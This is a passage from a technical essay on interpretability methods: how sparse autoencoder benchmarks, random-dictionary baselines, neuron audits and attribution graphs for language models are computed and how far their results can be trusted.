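SAEBench, a benchmark that Adam Karvonen and colleagues released in 2025, covers eight kinds of test. Only one of them does without human concepts.

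| Test | What it measures | Human labels it uses |
|---|---|---|
| Loss recovered | Prediction loss after substitution | None |
| Auto-interp | How well a written label lets a language model predict when the feature is active | No stored labels, but a language model writes and reads the descriptions |
| Sparse probing | Whether one feature, or a few, tracks a given concept | Profession, product type, sentiment, language, programming language, news topic |
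| Feature absorption | Whether a general feature goes silent where a more specific one is active | First letters of words |
| RAVEL | Whether an edit changes one fact and leaves related facts alone | Facts about named things, such as a city's country and language |
| Spurious correlation removal | Whether removing features rids a classifier of an unwanted cue | Pairs of labels, such as profession and gender |
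| Targeted probe perturbation | Whether removing the features for one class affects only that class | Class labels, such as professions |
| Unlearning | Whether suppressing features removes hazardous knowledge and spares the rest | Texts on hazardous biology, and exam questions with their answers |

In single-feature sparse probing, the operator starts with texts marked positive or negative for a concept such as sentiment. The procedure picks the feature whose average coefficient differs most between the two groups, then fits a simple classifier to that feature alone. Random guessing would score 0.5.

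An operator who knows no language could run this calculation, because the labels are ones and zeros. But each label records whether someone recognized the concept in a text. The operator couldn't label new texts given as code numbers, and would have had no reason to test for sentiment. The check as a whole is therefore semantic, even though the recognizing happened before the calculation. The absorption test is an odd case because its labels require only spelling, but the operator still couldn't produce them, since a code number such as 15002 doesn't show the token's first letter.

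RAVEL tests targeted editing. The operator encodes the word "Paris" with the SAE, swaps in some of the coefficients from "Tokyo", and decodes the result back into the model. A good edit makes the model place Paris in Japan while still giving French as the language spoken there. The score averages how well the edit changes the targeted fact and how well it leaves the others alone.

### Splitting, absorption and dictionaries that disagree

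Feature splitting happens when a single feature in a narrower dictionary becomes several in a wider one. Anthropic found the standard example in a small language model. One dictionary had a single feature for Base64, a way of writing binary data as letters and digits. A wider dictionary for the same model had three: one for the letters, one for the digits, and one for strings that decode to ordinary text. None of these four features is wrong. The dictionaries differ in how finely they divide, and dividing further always lowers the reconstruction error.

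Absorption is more troublesome. In *A is for Absorption*, David Chanin and colleagues describe a feature that was active on words beginning with S but not on the word "short", which had its own feature. The sparsity penalty explains why. Let $d_S$ be the direction for an initial S and $d_{short}$ the direction for the word. A dictionary with a separate feature for each direction needs both features whenever "short" occurs. If the second feature's direction is $d_S + d_{short}$ instead, that feature alone reconstructs the activation, and the first can stay off. The reconstruction is just as good with one fewer active feature. Someone who reads the first feature's top examples would label it "starts with S" and would be unlikely to notice the exception.

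In 2025, Patrick Leask and colleagues tested whether dictionaries of different widths contain the same units. They inserted features from a larger SAE into a smaller one. Some reduced the reconstruction error, so the smaller dictionary had missed something, while others duplicated what it already had. They also trained a second SAE on the feature directions of the first, and it split a feature for Einstein into parts resembling "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person", so widening a dictionary adds features that are not elementary. Leask and colleagues recommend choosing the width to suit the task, or looking for units by another method.

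Even two dictionaries of the same width can contain different features. In 2025, Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained SAEs with 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B, changing only the random starting weights, and only about 30% of the features matched. TopK SAEs were less stable than older ReLU SAEs. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up the activations, not a complete list of what the model uses.

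Even if training runs with different seeds found the same units, those units could still be the wrong ones. The sparsity penalty favors merging concepts that often occur together, whatever the starting weights, so every run may wrongly merge the same concepts.

### Recovering 3,200 known features

Artificial data gives the most direct test, because the right answer is known. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, drew 3,200 random directions in a space of 100 dimensions and built activations out of them, with 20 features active on average. They gave four SAE designs the correct dictionary size and the correct sparsity. For each true direction $f_i$ they then found the most similar decoder column:

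$$\text{Recovery}(f_i) = \max_j \cos(f_i,\, W_{dec,j})$$

In the easier version of the experiment, where all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. The other designs were JumpReLU, BatchTopK (which fixes the number of active features only on average over a batch) and Matryoshka (which nests smaller dictionaries inside larger ones). They explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. For BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 true directions had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with any learned direction.

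The more realistic version made some features up to 20,000 times as common as others. Explained variance did not distinguish the four designs, since each explained about 71%. But TopK recovered 43% of the features, while the other three recovered between 7 and 9%, nearly all of them among the most common.

This is a hard problem. Among 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, the largest cosine is about 0.5, so Donoho and Elad's guarantee of a unique answer covers only one active feature at a time, not 20. Real models also have far more room, with perhaps 160 active features in 2,304 dimensions. But TopK succeeded in the easier version, which shows that it was solvable. Korznikov and colleagues point out that the features in their test are independent of one another, and they expect correlations between real features to make recovery harder. On a separate benchmark with correlated features,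 TopK again did best, and the other designs again had high explained variance but low recovery.

### Dictionaries with random parts

With a real model there is no answer key, so Korznikov and colleagues turned to a control experiment. They trained ordinary SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with 73,728 features and 500 million tokens of web text. Alongside them they trained three handicapped versions:

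- The frozen decoder keeps its random feature directions throughout training, and only the encoder learns.
- The frozen encoder keeps its random patterns, so chance largely determines which inputs activate a feature. Training adjusts only the activation thresholds and the decoder.
- The soft-frozen decoder may move its directions, but each must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

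If the usual tests detect real features, trained SAEs should score much higher than the handicapped baselines. In the main comparison, the baselines scored 0.87 on interpretability against 0.90 for the trained SAEs, 0.69 against 0.72 on sparse probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 on editing. Some of the baselines' features also look interpretable. A language model labeled one of them "words expressing kindness and positive traits of individuals".

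These headline figures take the best baseline for each test, and no single baseline does well on all of them. The results for BatchTopK SAEs with 160 active features make this clear:

| Dictionary | Explained variance | Sparse probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

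The frozen decoder nearly matches the trained SAE on probing but does much worse on editing, while the soft-frozen decoder does the reverse. Korznikov and colleagues also ran significance tests across several layers, models and designs, with three seeds each. Trained SAEs were significantly better in 30 of 30 comparisons on explained variance, 21 of 30 on probing and 20 of 30 on editing. The claim that random dictionaries match trained ones is therefore too strong, but the margins are still very small for tests that are supposed to identify real features.

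Sparse probing is vulnerable to chance correlations because it picks the best match from more than 70,000 features, a few of which will correlate with sentiment or profession by chance. The editing score gives 0.5 to an edit that changes nothing, because it averages a 0 for the targeted fact with a 1 for leaving the others alone. On Llama-3-8B, one frozen dictionary collapsed, with an explained variance of zero and probing at chance, yet it still scored 0.485 on editing. The trained SAE scored 0.527, so the editing test can hardly distinguish a good dictionary from a collapsed one at that layer.

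The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than it sounds. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point $r$ can be written as

$$d = 0.8\,r + 0.6\,u$$

where $u$ is any perpendicular direction of length 1, and training is free to choose it. The feature then has a cosine of 0.6 with $u$. Two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so 0.6 is a great deal of learning. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a given true feature has practically no chance of lying within the permitted distance of a random start. That is correct, but it concerns a cosine of 0.8 with the true feature, and a feature at 0.6 may do most of the same work. This baseline's encoder also learns without restriction.

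A stricter version of the baseline partly answers this objection. Requiring a cosine of 0.95 shrinks the learned component to about 0.31 and lowers explained variance, the measure of reconstruction, to 0.691. Scores on probing and editing, the tests that use human labels, fall less, to 0.637 and 0.681.

### Features of an untrained network

One can also randomize the model instead of the dictionary. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained ordinary TopK SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared each trained model with the same network before training, and with versions whose trained weights they had replaced with random numbers of similar size. A large Llama model labeled 100 features from each SAE, and they measured how well the labels predicted the features'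 activity.

In the larger models, features from the random networks scored about as well as features from the trained network. A language model could describe the random networks' features accurately even though those networks had learned nothing about language.

A control experiment suggests why labels can score well even on features from random networks. Heap and colleagues also ran a trained model while giving every occurrence of a token a fresh random vector, so that "river" had a different vector each time. Labels then did no better than chance. In the random networks, each token keeps its own vector, and enough of that vector survives the random layers for an SAE to find a feature for "river". The label "the word river" predicts this feature well, even though its meaning comes from the vocabulary and the network only preserved it.

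Heap and colleagues suspected that the trained models' features were more abstract, and they found a simple measure that reflects this. Let $p_t$ be the share of a feature's total activation that falls on token $t$ in its top examples. The entropy is

$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log_2 p_t$$

A feature active on a single token has an entropy of 0 bits, and one spread evenly over eight tokens has 3 bits. The entropy rose from layer to layer in trained models, as one would expect if later features respond to more than individual words, but tended to stay low in random networks.

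This measure passes the token-renaming test, since it only counts how activity spreads over token codes. The check that relied on understanding language failed to separate a trained network from a random one, and this measure did better. High entropy doesn't guarantee good features, though. The control with fresh random vectors had consistently high entropy, but its features were meaningless.

### Replies from the defenders

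Heap and colleagues offer one defense of SAEs. A random network still transforms its input, and an SAE that finds token features there may be describing that simple transformation correctly. On this view, the mistake is to take a good interpretability score as evidence of learned computation. Korznikov and colleagues likewise describe their work as a critique of evaluation methods and "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm".

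The random-network result also has limits. It was weaker in the smallest Pythia models, and Anthropic's 2023 study had found that interpretability scores differed between random and trained one-layer networks. Karvonen and colleagues found a clear advantage for trained networks when they looked for meaningful structure in chess models. Heap and colleagues reply that board games may differ from language. Rare concepts in language often have their own rare words, while a chess concept such as a knight fork has no token of its own.

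The best positive evidence comes from a test of whether features act separately. Ma, Mei and Sala (2026), in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, took the 16 most active features on a prompt, removed many different subsets of them, and measured the effect on the model's behavior each time. If $g(S)$ is the response when only the subset $S$ remains, separate effects should simply add up:

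$$g(S) \approx \theta_0 + \sum_{i \in S} \theta_i$$

They then repeated the experiment with blends of the same 16 features, chosen so that the blends spanned the same space and had the same total. Adding up individual effects worked better for the SAE's features than for the blends in all 18 combinations of model and behavior. For subject-verb agreement in Mistral-7B, the sum left 2.2% of the variation unexplained with the SAE's features and 12.0% with the blends. People chose which behaviors to test, but the comparison itself is arithmetic.

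However, the blends put the model under more unusual conditions. Removing an ordinary feature sets its contribution to zero. SAE coefficients are never negative, but with three features, keeping one blended contribution can leave two features at two thirds of their strength and the third at minus one third. Some of the extra interaction may come from activations that hardly ever occur in normal use. A comparison with the frozen dictionaries of Korznikov and colleagues would be more informative, because the features in those dictionaries can also be removed one at a time.

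All these tests are best used to reject dictionaries. A dictionary that explains little variance, or whose features nobody can describe, is probably bad. But a dictionary can reconstruct well and still have the wrong features, as three of the four designs in the synthetic experiment did. The frozen dictionaries and random networks show that the wrong features can also get good labels. Korznikov and colleagues recommend training the frozen versions alongside any new design and reporting the gap between the two on each test.

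### Neurons instead

Neurons avoid some of these problems. They are already part of the model, so using them involves no choice of seed or width and no reconstruction error. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that MLP neurons are as sparse a set of units as SAE features, and they built circuits directly from neurons. Sparsity doesn't show whether each neuron does one thing, and recent studies of that question rely on different kinds of evidence.

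Cammarata reports that 90% of neuron poles have one main job, based on what the essay calls preliminary audits. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% are not yet understood. These are judgments about meaning, and Cammarata says the 90% figure also depends on how one treats weak activations. For example, a neuron for Donald Trump also activates weakly for MAGA hats and people around him.

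The clearest example of how much this judgment depends on the reader is a neuron that began by detecting the letters "iy". Over training it came to detect "diy", and later "do it yourself", a phrase that doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata counts this as one function that was extended, which is reasonable if you know that "diy" stands for "do it yourself". Someone who saw only code numbers would see a neuron active on seemingly unrelated sequences. They might notice that the sequences occur in similar contexts, but that wouldn't tell them whether to count one function or two.

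The standard has also changed. In 2023, Anthropic's raters scored neurons in a small language model on a scale up to 14, and the median score was 0. The same year, an OpenAI project that Cammarata started found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable. Cammarata attributes the improvement to better tools and more modern models. That may well be right, but the 1.7% and 90% figures measure different things, so the difference is weak evidence of how much neurons have changed.

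The question of how finely to divide also applies to neurons. When Cammarata trained image models across a 300-fold range of sizes, the small ones had a single car neuron, while the large ones had neurons for many specific kinds of car. This looks like feature splitting in an SAE, with network size in place of dictionary width. But the model's designers had already fixed the network's size, so the interpretability researcher doesn't have to choose it.

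Shone and Dunlap based their figure of about 1% on a narrower criterion, whether a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at the same moment. They read what a neuron adds with the J-lens, which Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* to find the concepts a model is ready to put into words. Applying the lens is a calculation, but whoever decides whether two of the resulting words are unrelated must know what they mean. Shone and Dunlap also switched neurons off and moved their outputs to other layers, and the effects of those interventions can be measured without interpreting anything.

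Their 1% and Cammarata's 90% are compatible, but one doesn't confirm the other. A neuron could serve five unrelated functions on five different occasions without ever adding two concepts at once.

Tigges and colleagues come closest to counting a neuron's jobs numerically. For each neuron, they trace which neurons drive it and which use its output, then cluster these small circuits into modes. Most neurons had a single mode, or one that mattered far more than the rest. A neuron for Colorado had a rare second mode for "tornado". This clustering could in principle run on code numbers, although someone must still decide how different two circuits must be to count as separate modes. Naming the modes, which happens afterward, does require language.

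Critics have so far concentrated on how far these results extend. The model that Tigges and colleagues studied is a mixture of experts, in which a router sends each token to a few specialized blocks. In two other models of this kind, inneratom-ai found that much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from how the router sorted the tokens. Grouping the same tokens with an ordinary clustering algorithm made the neurons look nearly as selective. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asks which texts the neurons were tested on and suggests trying gibberish, jailbreaks and patterns that the model must learn from the prompt. Clear results on familiar text help only a little if the purpose is to anticipate bad behavior in unfamiliar situations.

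Another way to judge the units is by their usefulness, which again requires human labels. In their second post, Shone and Dunlap selected neurons using each neuron's top passages, description and J-lens readings, then used those neurons to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labeled examples. inneratom-ai has announced a labeling study to test the 90% figure, which will need its own rule for what counts as one job.

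## Computing an attribution graph

To explain why a model gave a particular answer, we need to know which features acted on which others, and even a dictionary of well-chosen features doesn't show this. An attribution graph does, for a single prompt and a single output token. Ameisen and colleagues developed the usual method on an 18-layer research model. The method starts with a prompt, a target token and a trained cross-layer transcoder (CLT). Each CLT feature reads from one layer and writes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones.

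The main example is the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the model completes with "DAG". The group is fictional, so the model can't have memorized its acronym. The tokenizer marks capitals with a separate caps-lock token, so the token to explain is "dag", which the model gives a probability of 0.992.

### Replacing the MLPs

The first step is to replace the MLP's output at each layer with the CLT's reconstruction of it. Attention runs as before. Ameisen and colleagues call the result the replacement model.

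The replacement model copies the original only roughly. With the largest CLT, which has 10 million features, its top next token matched the original's on 50% of test prompts. The test used only tokens that the original model predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence, which excluded easy cases. Even so, the gap is large, partly because errors build up across layers. Each layer's features are computed from an activation that earlier errors have shifted, and the CLT never trained on activations like that.

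To explain what the original model did, the researchers tie the copy to the original's run on one prompt. At every layer $\ell$ and token position $c$, they add back the part of the MLP output that the CLT missed:

$$e_c^\ell = y_c^\ell - \hat{y}_c^\ell$$

This vector becomes an error node, which feeds later nodes but has no inputs of its own. They also hold fixed the original run's attention patterns, which set how much each position draws on earlier ones, and the denominators used in that run to rescale the model's vectors. On that prompt, this "local replacement model" has exactly the same activations and logits as the original model.

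The exact match is not evidence that the features are right, because the error nodes make up for whatever the CLT gets wrong. A dictionary of random directions, like the frozen ones Korznikov and colleagues tested, would also match exactly, but with larger error nodes. *DifFRACT* (2026), which computes such graphs for image generators, notes that a graph's usefulness depends on its features matching meaningful concepts rather than arbitrary directions.

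### From one feature to another

The graph has four kinds of node: the prompt's token embeddings, the active features at each position, the error nodes, and the candidate output tokens. Ameisen and colleagues include enough candidates to cover 95% of the probability, up to ten, though fewer than three usually suffice.

An edge measures how much a source $s$ contributes directly to a target $t$. If $s$ is a feature with coefficient $a_s$, the edge is

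$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

The virtual weight $w_{s \to t}$ is the amount that one unit of $s$ adds to the input of $t$. The original model doesn't store any such number, so it has to be calculated from the dictionary and the model together:

$$w_{s \to t} = \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} \big(W_{dec,s}^{\ell_s \to \ell}\big)^\top J_{c_s,\ell \to c_t,\ell_t}\; W_{enc,t}^{\ell_t}$$

The vector on the left is what $s$ writes at layer $\ell$. The matrix $J$ maps it to the layer and position where $t$ reads. The product with $t$'s encoder row then measures how well the result fits the pattern that $t$ responds to. The sum is over layers because a CLT feature writes at several of them.

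$J$ is the sum of all the routes between the two places. At each layer, a route either stays in the residual stream or passes through an attention head, which multiplies the vector by a fixed matrix and by the frozen attention weight. No route goes through an MLP or another feature, so an edge includes only direct effects. In the acronym example, a feature active on "Digital" can reach the final "N" only through attention, because they are at different positions.

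The frozen parts are what make the contributions add up. The vector that $t$ reads is then a plain sum of embeddings, feature outputs and errors, each carried along its routes. The dot product of the encoder row with a sum is the sum of the separate dot products. The target's input before its activation function is therefore

$$h_t = \sum_s A_{s \to t}$$

plus a constant if the encoder has a bias. Without the freezing, doubling $a_s$ could change where the model attends and how much it rescales the vector, so the source's contribution wouldn't simply double.

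Suppose a feature has three inputs. One source has a coefficient of 2.0 and a virtual weight of 0.5, another has a coefficient of 4.0 and a weight of −0.1, and an error node contributes 0.3. Then

$$h_t = 2.0 \times 0.5 + 4.0 \times (-0.1) + 0.3 = 1.0 - 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.9$$

With a JumpReLU threshold of 0.6, the feature's coefficient is 0.9, and the three edges add up to that value. If the threshold were 1.0, the feature would be off and would not appear in the graph.

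*circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) is an open-source version of the method for models of up to 14 billion parameters. One backward pass from a target gives all its incoming edges, so the compute required grows with the number of targets. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) traces back from only the 7,500 most influential features so that its graphs fit in memory. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) still uses the same edge formula, with the same parts frozen.

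### Pruning by influence

Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. To decide which parts to keep, Ameisen and colleagues first turn each node's inputs into shares, ignoring their signs:

$$M_{ts} = \frac{|A_{s \to t}|}{\sum_{s'} |A_{s' \to t}|}$$

In the example the absolute values are 1.0, 0.4 and 0.3, which add up to 1.7, so the shares are 0.588, 0.235 and 0.176.

A source can also influence the output through other nodes. To measure the strength of a path, one multiplies the shares along it. Adding up the paths of every length gives the influence matrix:

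$$B = M + M^2 + M^3 + \cdots = (I - M)^{-1} - I$$

The entries of $M^2$ cover paths of two edges, those of $M^3$ cover paths of three, and so on. The series is finite because edges only run forward through the layers. A node's influence score is its entry in the output token's row of $B$. If there are several output tokens, the score is the average of the node's entries in their rows, weighted by the tokens' probabilities.

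Suppose that the feature above is the only input to the only output token. Its influence is 1, and its sources have influences of 0.588, 0.235 and 0.176. The four influences sum to 2, and adding them from largest to smallest gives running totals of 50%, 79%, 91% and 100% of that sum. The default threshold of 0.8 keeps nodes as long as the running total stays within 80%, so it keeps only the feature and its strongest source. A threshold of 0.95 would also keep the negative source. Under the default, the pruned graph has a single edge into the feature, with a weight of +1.0, although the feature's real input was 0.9.

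A second pass scores each remaining edge by its share times the target's influence, keeps the edges that make up about 98% of the total score, and removes the rest.

Ameisen and colleagues report what remains of the graph at different node thresholds for another acronym prompt. Completeness is roughly the share of the important nodes' inputs that the graph still accounts for, counting removed nodes as error.

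| Threshold | Nodes kept | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.9 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.8 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.7 | 27 | 0.58 |

Default pruning typically cuts the number of nodes about tenfold and the number of edges about 500-fold, and reduces the behavior explained by about 20%. Ameisen and colleagues call their pruning thresholds arbitrary. They chose them by hand to make the graph readable for a person while keeping the important paths.

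Influence tracks what happens inside the model reasonably well. In ablations of every feature on 20 prompts, influence predicted the effect on the output better than the direct edge or the feature's coefficient did. For pairs of features, the rank correlation between influence and the effect of ablation was 0.72. But because influence ignores signs, inputs that cancel out can get most of the shares. If a node's inputs are +10, −10 and +0.9, the first two get 96% of the shares, and the third, which equals the net input, gets 4%.

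### What a person wrote in the acronym diagram

The published diagram for "DAG" has three main paths, starting from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". Each path leads from features for the word to features that promote its first letter in the right place. Those features lead to features that promote "DAG" and to the output. The diagram also includes features for being inside an acronym.

The graph is drawn from lists of numbers. For example, one late feature at the final "N" is labeled 'say "_DA_"'. Its three largest inputs are +0.098 from a feature on "Digital", +0.083 from a feature on "Analytics" and +0.071 from an error node at layer 12, which represents something the dictionary failed to capture. The feature contributes +0.042 directly to the output "dag".

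| Part of the published graph | Where it came from |
|---|---|
| Nodes, with their layers and positions | Computation |
| Edge weights, such as +0.098 | Computation |
| The probability of 0.992 for "dag" | Computation |
| Example texts and promoted tokens for each feature | Computation |
| Labels such as "digital" and 'say "_DA_"' | A person, after reading those texts and tokens |
| Boxes that merge features with the same role, and their names | A person |
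| The choice of boxes for the simplified diagram | A person |

People made the last choice partly based on what interested them. Ameisen and colleagues say their simplified diagrams often leave out parts that are necessary but "boring", and that they deliberately did not measure how much of the behavior the diagrams explain. The 20% loss therefore applies to the pruned graph, and the simplified diagrams have no comparable figure.

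Other groups divide the work similarly. In *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026), a program computes the graph and human experts derive the final circuit from it. Hanna and colleagues describe labeling and grouping as "highly manual processes".

### The same graph in code numbers

Suppose an operator who knows no language gets the acronym prompt as a row of code numbers, with 6650 as the target. Running the model and the encoder gives the same coefficients as before. Subtracting the CLT's output from the MLP's gives the same error nodes. Freezing the attention patterns and denominators only requires storing numbers from the original run.

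The edges don't change either, since every factor in the formula is a coefficient, a vector or a matrix. Each token's embedding moves with its new code, so an edge from an embedding also keeps its value. The operator chooses the output nodes by sorting probabilities, and prunes the graph by taking absolute values, inverting a matrix and sorting again. The edge of +0.098 keeps that value, and the output node for 6650 still has a probability of 0.992.

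Every operation from the replacement model to the pruned graph is therefore structural. Someone could compute the whole graph without knowing that the prompt is about an acronym or that the model answered correctly.

### What the graph leaves out

The most serious gap comes from freezing attention. The graph shows what information attention moves between positions, but not why the model moves it. Ameisen and colleagues give the example "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which the model continues with "Sally". The graph has edges from features for the earlier "Sally" to features that promote "Sally" now. It is missing the interesting part, which is that attention goes back to the earlier "Sally" because it came after "Aunt".

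The same thing happens with a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended. The graph traces the answer "B" to the token "B" among the options, but doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct. Freezing attention fixes the answer, so the choice must depend on attention. Ameisen and colleagues say they found many cases where this problem made their graphs "essentially useless". It may also explain why "National" has so little influence in the acronym graph, since they suspect that the word mainly affects where the model attends.

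Error nodes can also hide the computation. When Claude 3.5 Haiku refused a request for malware that had its letters scrambled, almost all the nodes at the scrambled tokens were error nodes. The graph contained features related to refusal, but nobody could trace them to their source.

A graph also omits features that are off, even when their being off matters. Claude 3.5 Haiku has "can't answer" features, which other features suppress when the question is about a familiar person. To explain a made-up answer, we need to know what kept these features off, but the graph doesn't show them by default.

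The CLT can change the structure of the computation. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", separate transcoders for each layer gave a path of seven Copenhagen features in a row, while the CLT merged them into features in layer 1. The merged graph is easier to read but hides a loop in which Copenhagen and Denmark features strengthen each other from layer to layer. If the original model also has this loop, the CLT graph misrepresents how the model reaches its answer.

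Ameisen and colleagues looked for such differences by disturbing the local replacement model and the original in the same way. One layer later, the resulting changes in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but they became less similar with every layer. Attention was frozen in both models, so the test couldn't detect errors caused by freezing it.

### When an intervention changes the selection

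A graph is an exact breakdown of one run, but researchers also use it to predict the effect of changing a feature. If $s$ contributes 1.0 to $t$, removing $s$ should lower $t$'s input by 1.0. Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, tested such predictions between SAEs at neighboring layers of three small Pythia models. Most of the SAEs were TopK, and those in the main comparison keep the 16 highest-scoring of their 32,768 features.

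The usual prediction assumes that the next layer's SAE will keep selecting the same features. In five public pairs of TopK SAEs, zeroing one feature changed the next layer's selection in 74 to 89% of cases. Even reducing the feature to 90% of its strength changed the selection in 19 to 25% of cases.

For example, suppose an SAE keeps the two highest-scoring features, and three candidates score 5.0, 3.0 and 2.9. An intervention lowers the second score to 2.8 and raises the third to 3.0. The true coefficients go from (5.0, 3.0, 0) to (5.0, 0, 3.0), but the usual method predicts (5.0, 2.8, 0). The third feature's coefficient changed by 3.0 even though its score changed by 0.1. In Li's data, when the selection changed, the features that entered or left it accounted for 73 to 84% of the squared change in coefficients.

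Li calls the distance between a feature's score and the point where its selection would change its margin. The proposed margin graph predicts the new score of every feature, including those that are off, and then selects again. Let $p$ be the scores, $\widehat{\Delta p}$ their predicted changes and $z$ the old coefficients, and let $P$ keep only the features that were already on. The two predictions are

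$$\hat{z}^{\,standard} = z + P\,\widehat{\Delta p}, \qquad \hat{z}^{\,margin} = \text{TopK}\big(p + \widehat{\Delta p}\big)$$

On the main pair, from Pythia-70M, selecting again cut the median error from 0.739 to 0.121 when one feature was set to zero. An error of 0 means the prediction was exact, and predicting no change would give an error of 1. Most of the gain came from the new selection. In a comparison that pooled three strengths of intervention, a control that predicted every feature's score but kept the old cutoff had an error of 0.516, against 0.033 for the margin graph.

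Li proves that the margin graph is exact if the part of the model between the two SAEs responds linearly to the intervention. That assumption holds less well for larger interventions. When Li zeroed all 16 active features at once, the margin graph had a slightly higher error than the standard one (0.670 against 0.631). The margin graph was also slower for 48 interventions on a graphics processor, taking 3.5 times as long as rerunning that part of the model, which gives the exact answer.

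The margin graph's better coefficients did not improve predictions of the model's output. Li put each graph's predicted coefficients back into the model and measured the model's preference for the right verb form after phrases such as "The author near the cabinets". The margin graph's average error was 0.285, worse than both the standard graph's 0.146 and the 0.237 from predicting no change.

The reason is the reconstruction error, the part of the activation that the SAE fails to reconstruct. In the small example, the SAE's output loses 3.0 units of one direction and gains 3.0 of another, although the model's own activation may have barely changed. Normally the reconstruction error shifts the opposite way and cancels the excess. Li's test held the reconstruction error at its old value, so the whole jump in the SAE's output entered the model. Even the true new coefficients gave an error of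 0.269 in this test, so poor prediction of the coefficients can't be the main problem. The standard graph avoids these jumps because it never adds a new feature. But this evidence comes from one grammatical task on one pair of SAEs.

Features near the cutoff also help explain why graphs from different training runs disagree. Li trained SAEs from several random starts and rewrote one run's graph using combinations of another run's features. This recovered 85% of the graph using all of the other run's features, but only 47% using just the selected ones. Adding the 10% of unselected features closest to the cutoff made up 73% of the difference. Two graphs can therefore look less alike than they are, because small differences between dictionaries change which features near the cutoff are selected.

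It is unclear how much of this carries over to the CLTs of Ameisen and colleagues, because Li tested SAEs, not transcoders. The problem was also much smaller for a pair of SAEs with ReLU, where a feature's coefficient grows smoothly from zero. The standard graph's error for that pair was only 0.075. A JumpReLU feature's coefficient jumps from zero to its threshold, so the same fault should occur, but Li did not measure how large it would be.

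### Why labels would not repair these faults

In these cases, part of the calculation is missing. If a feature's score is just below the cutoff, calling the feature "plural nouns" doesn't reveal that a small change will switch it on. An error node remains unexplained even when everything around it has a name. An operator who knew the features only by code numbers could still address these problems by repeating the selection, updating the reconstruction error, training a better dictionary, or calculating which pairs of features direct attention.

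Someone who understands the prompt can sometimes guess a missing step. For the multiple-choice question, Ameisen and colleagues found three features that seemed to mark the correct option. When they activated these features on option C, the model answered "C". They suspect that such features guide attention, an idea that came from their understanding of the question and from further experiments rather than from the original graph.

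Labels can make a gap in the graph harder to notice. An edge from "Sally" to 'say "Sally"' looks like a complete explanation, although it leaves out why the model attended to that word. Replacing the labels with code numbers would change neither the edge's weight nor the gap, but readers would be unlikely to mistake the edge for an explanation.

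## Choosing the behavior and testing the circuit by ablation

An attribution graph explains one answer to one prompt, and researchers have to choose both. Ameisen and colleagues chose the acronym prompt and the token "dag" before computing the graph. To find the circuit for a whole behavior, researchers supply a set of prompts that bring out the behavior, the output they expect, and a measure of how strongly the model favors that output. Often they also supply contrast pairs, pairs of inputs that differ in one chosen respect.

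### Sentences that differ in one respect

The standard example is subject-verb agreement. After "The parents", a model should prefer "are" to "is", and after "The parent" it should do the opposite. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, looked for circuits behind four versions of this task, and Arora and colleagues used the same four:

| Type of sentence | Original | Verb | Changed version | Verb |
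|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | The parents | are | The parent | is |
| Inside a relative clause | The athlete that the managers | like | The athlete that the manager | likes |
| Across a relative clause | The athlete that the managers like | does | The athletes that the managers like | do |
| Across a prepositional phrase | The secretaries near the cars | have | The secretary near the cars | has |

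Writing these pairs takes knowledge of grammatical number, and spotting a final "s" is not enough. In "The secretary near the cars", the nearest noun is plural but the verb must be singular, so the writer has to know which noun is the subject. An operator who saw only code numbers could find thousands of single-token swaps that change the model's answer, including "parent" for "parents", but couldn't tell which of them concern grammatical number.

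The choice of contrast also affects which components the circuit contains. Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025), in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, studied gender bias with sentences such as "The doctor offered apples to the nurse because she had too many of them". Such a sentence can reasonably be changed in several ways, and Haklay and colleagues note that each would pick out different kinds of components. To avoid choosing one, they averaged over four versions of the sentences.

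The usual measure for such pairs is the logit difference. If $y$ is the right verb and $y'$ the wrong one, then

$$m(x) = \text{logit}(y) - \text{logit}(y')$$

A difference of 4.0 means the model gives "are" about 55 times the probability of "is", since $e^{4.0} \approx 55$. Raising both logits equally doesn't change $m$, so a neuron that promotes plural verbs affects $m$ but one that promotes all verbs equally does not.

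Everything after this point is arithmetic. Once someone has written the pairs, the operator needs only the index numbers of the tokens.

### Ablation, faithfulness and completeness

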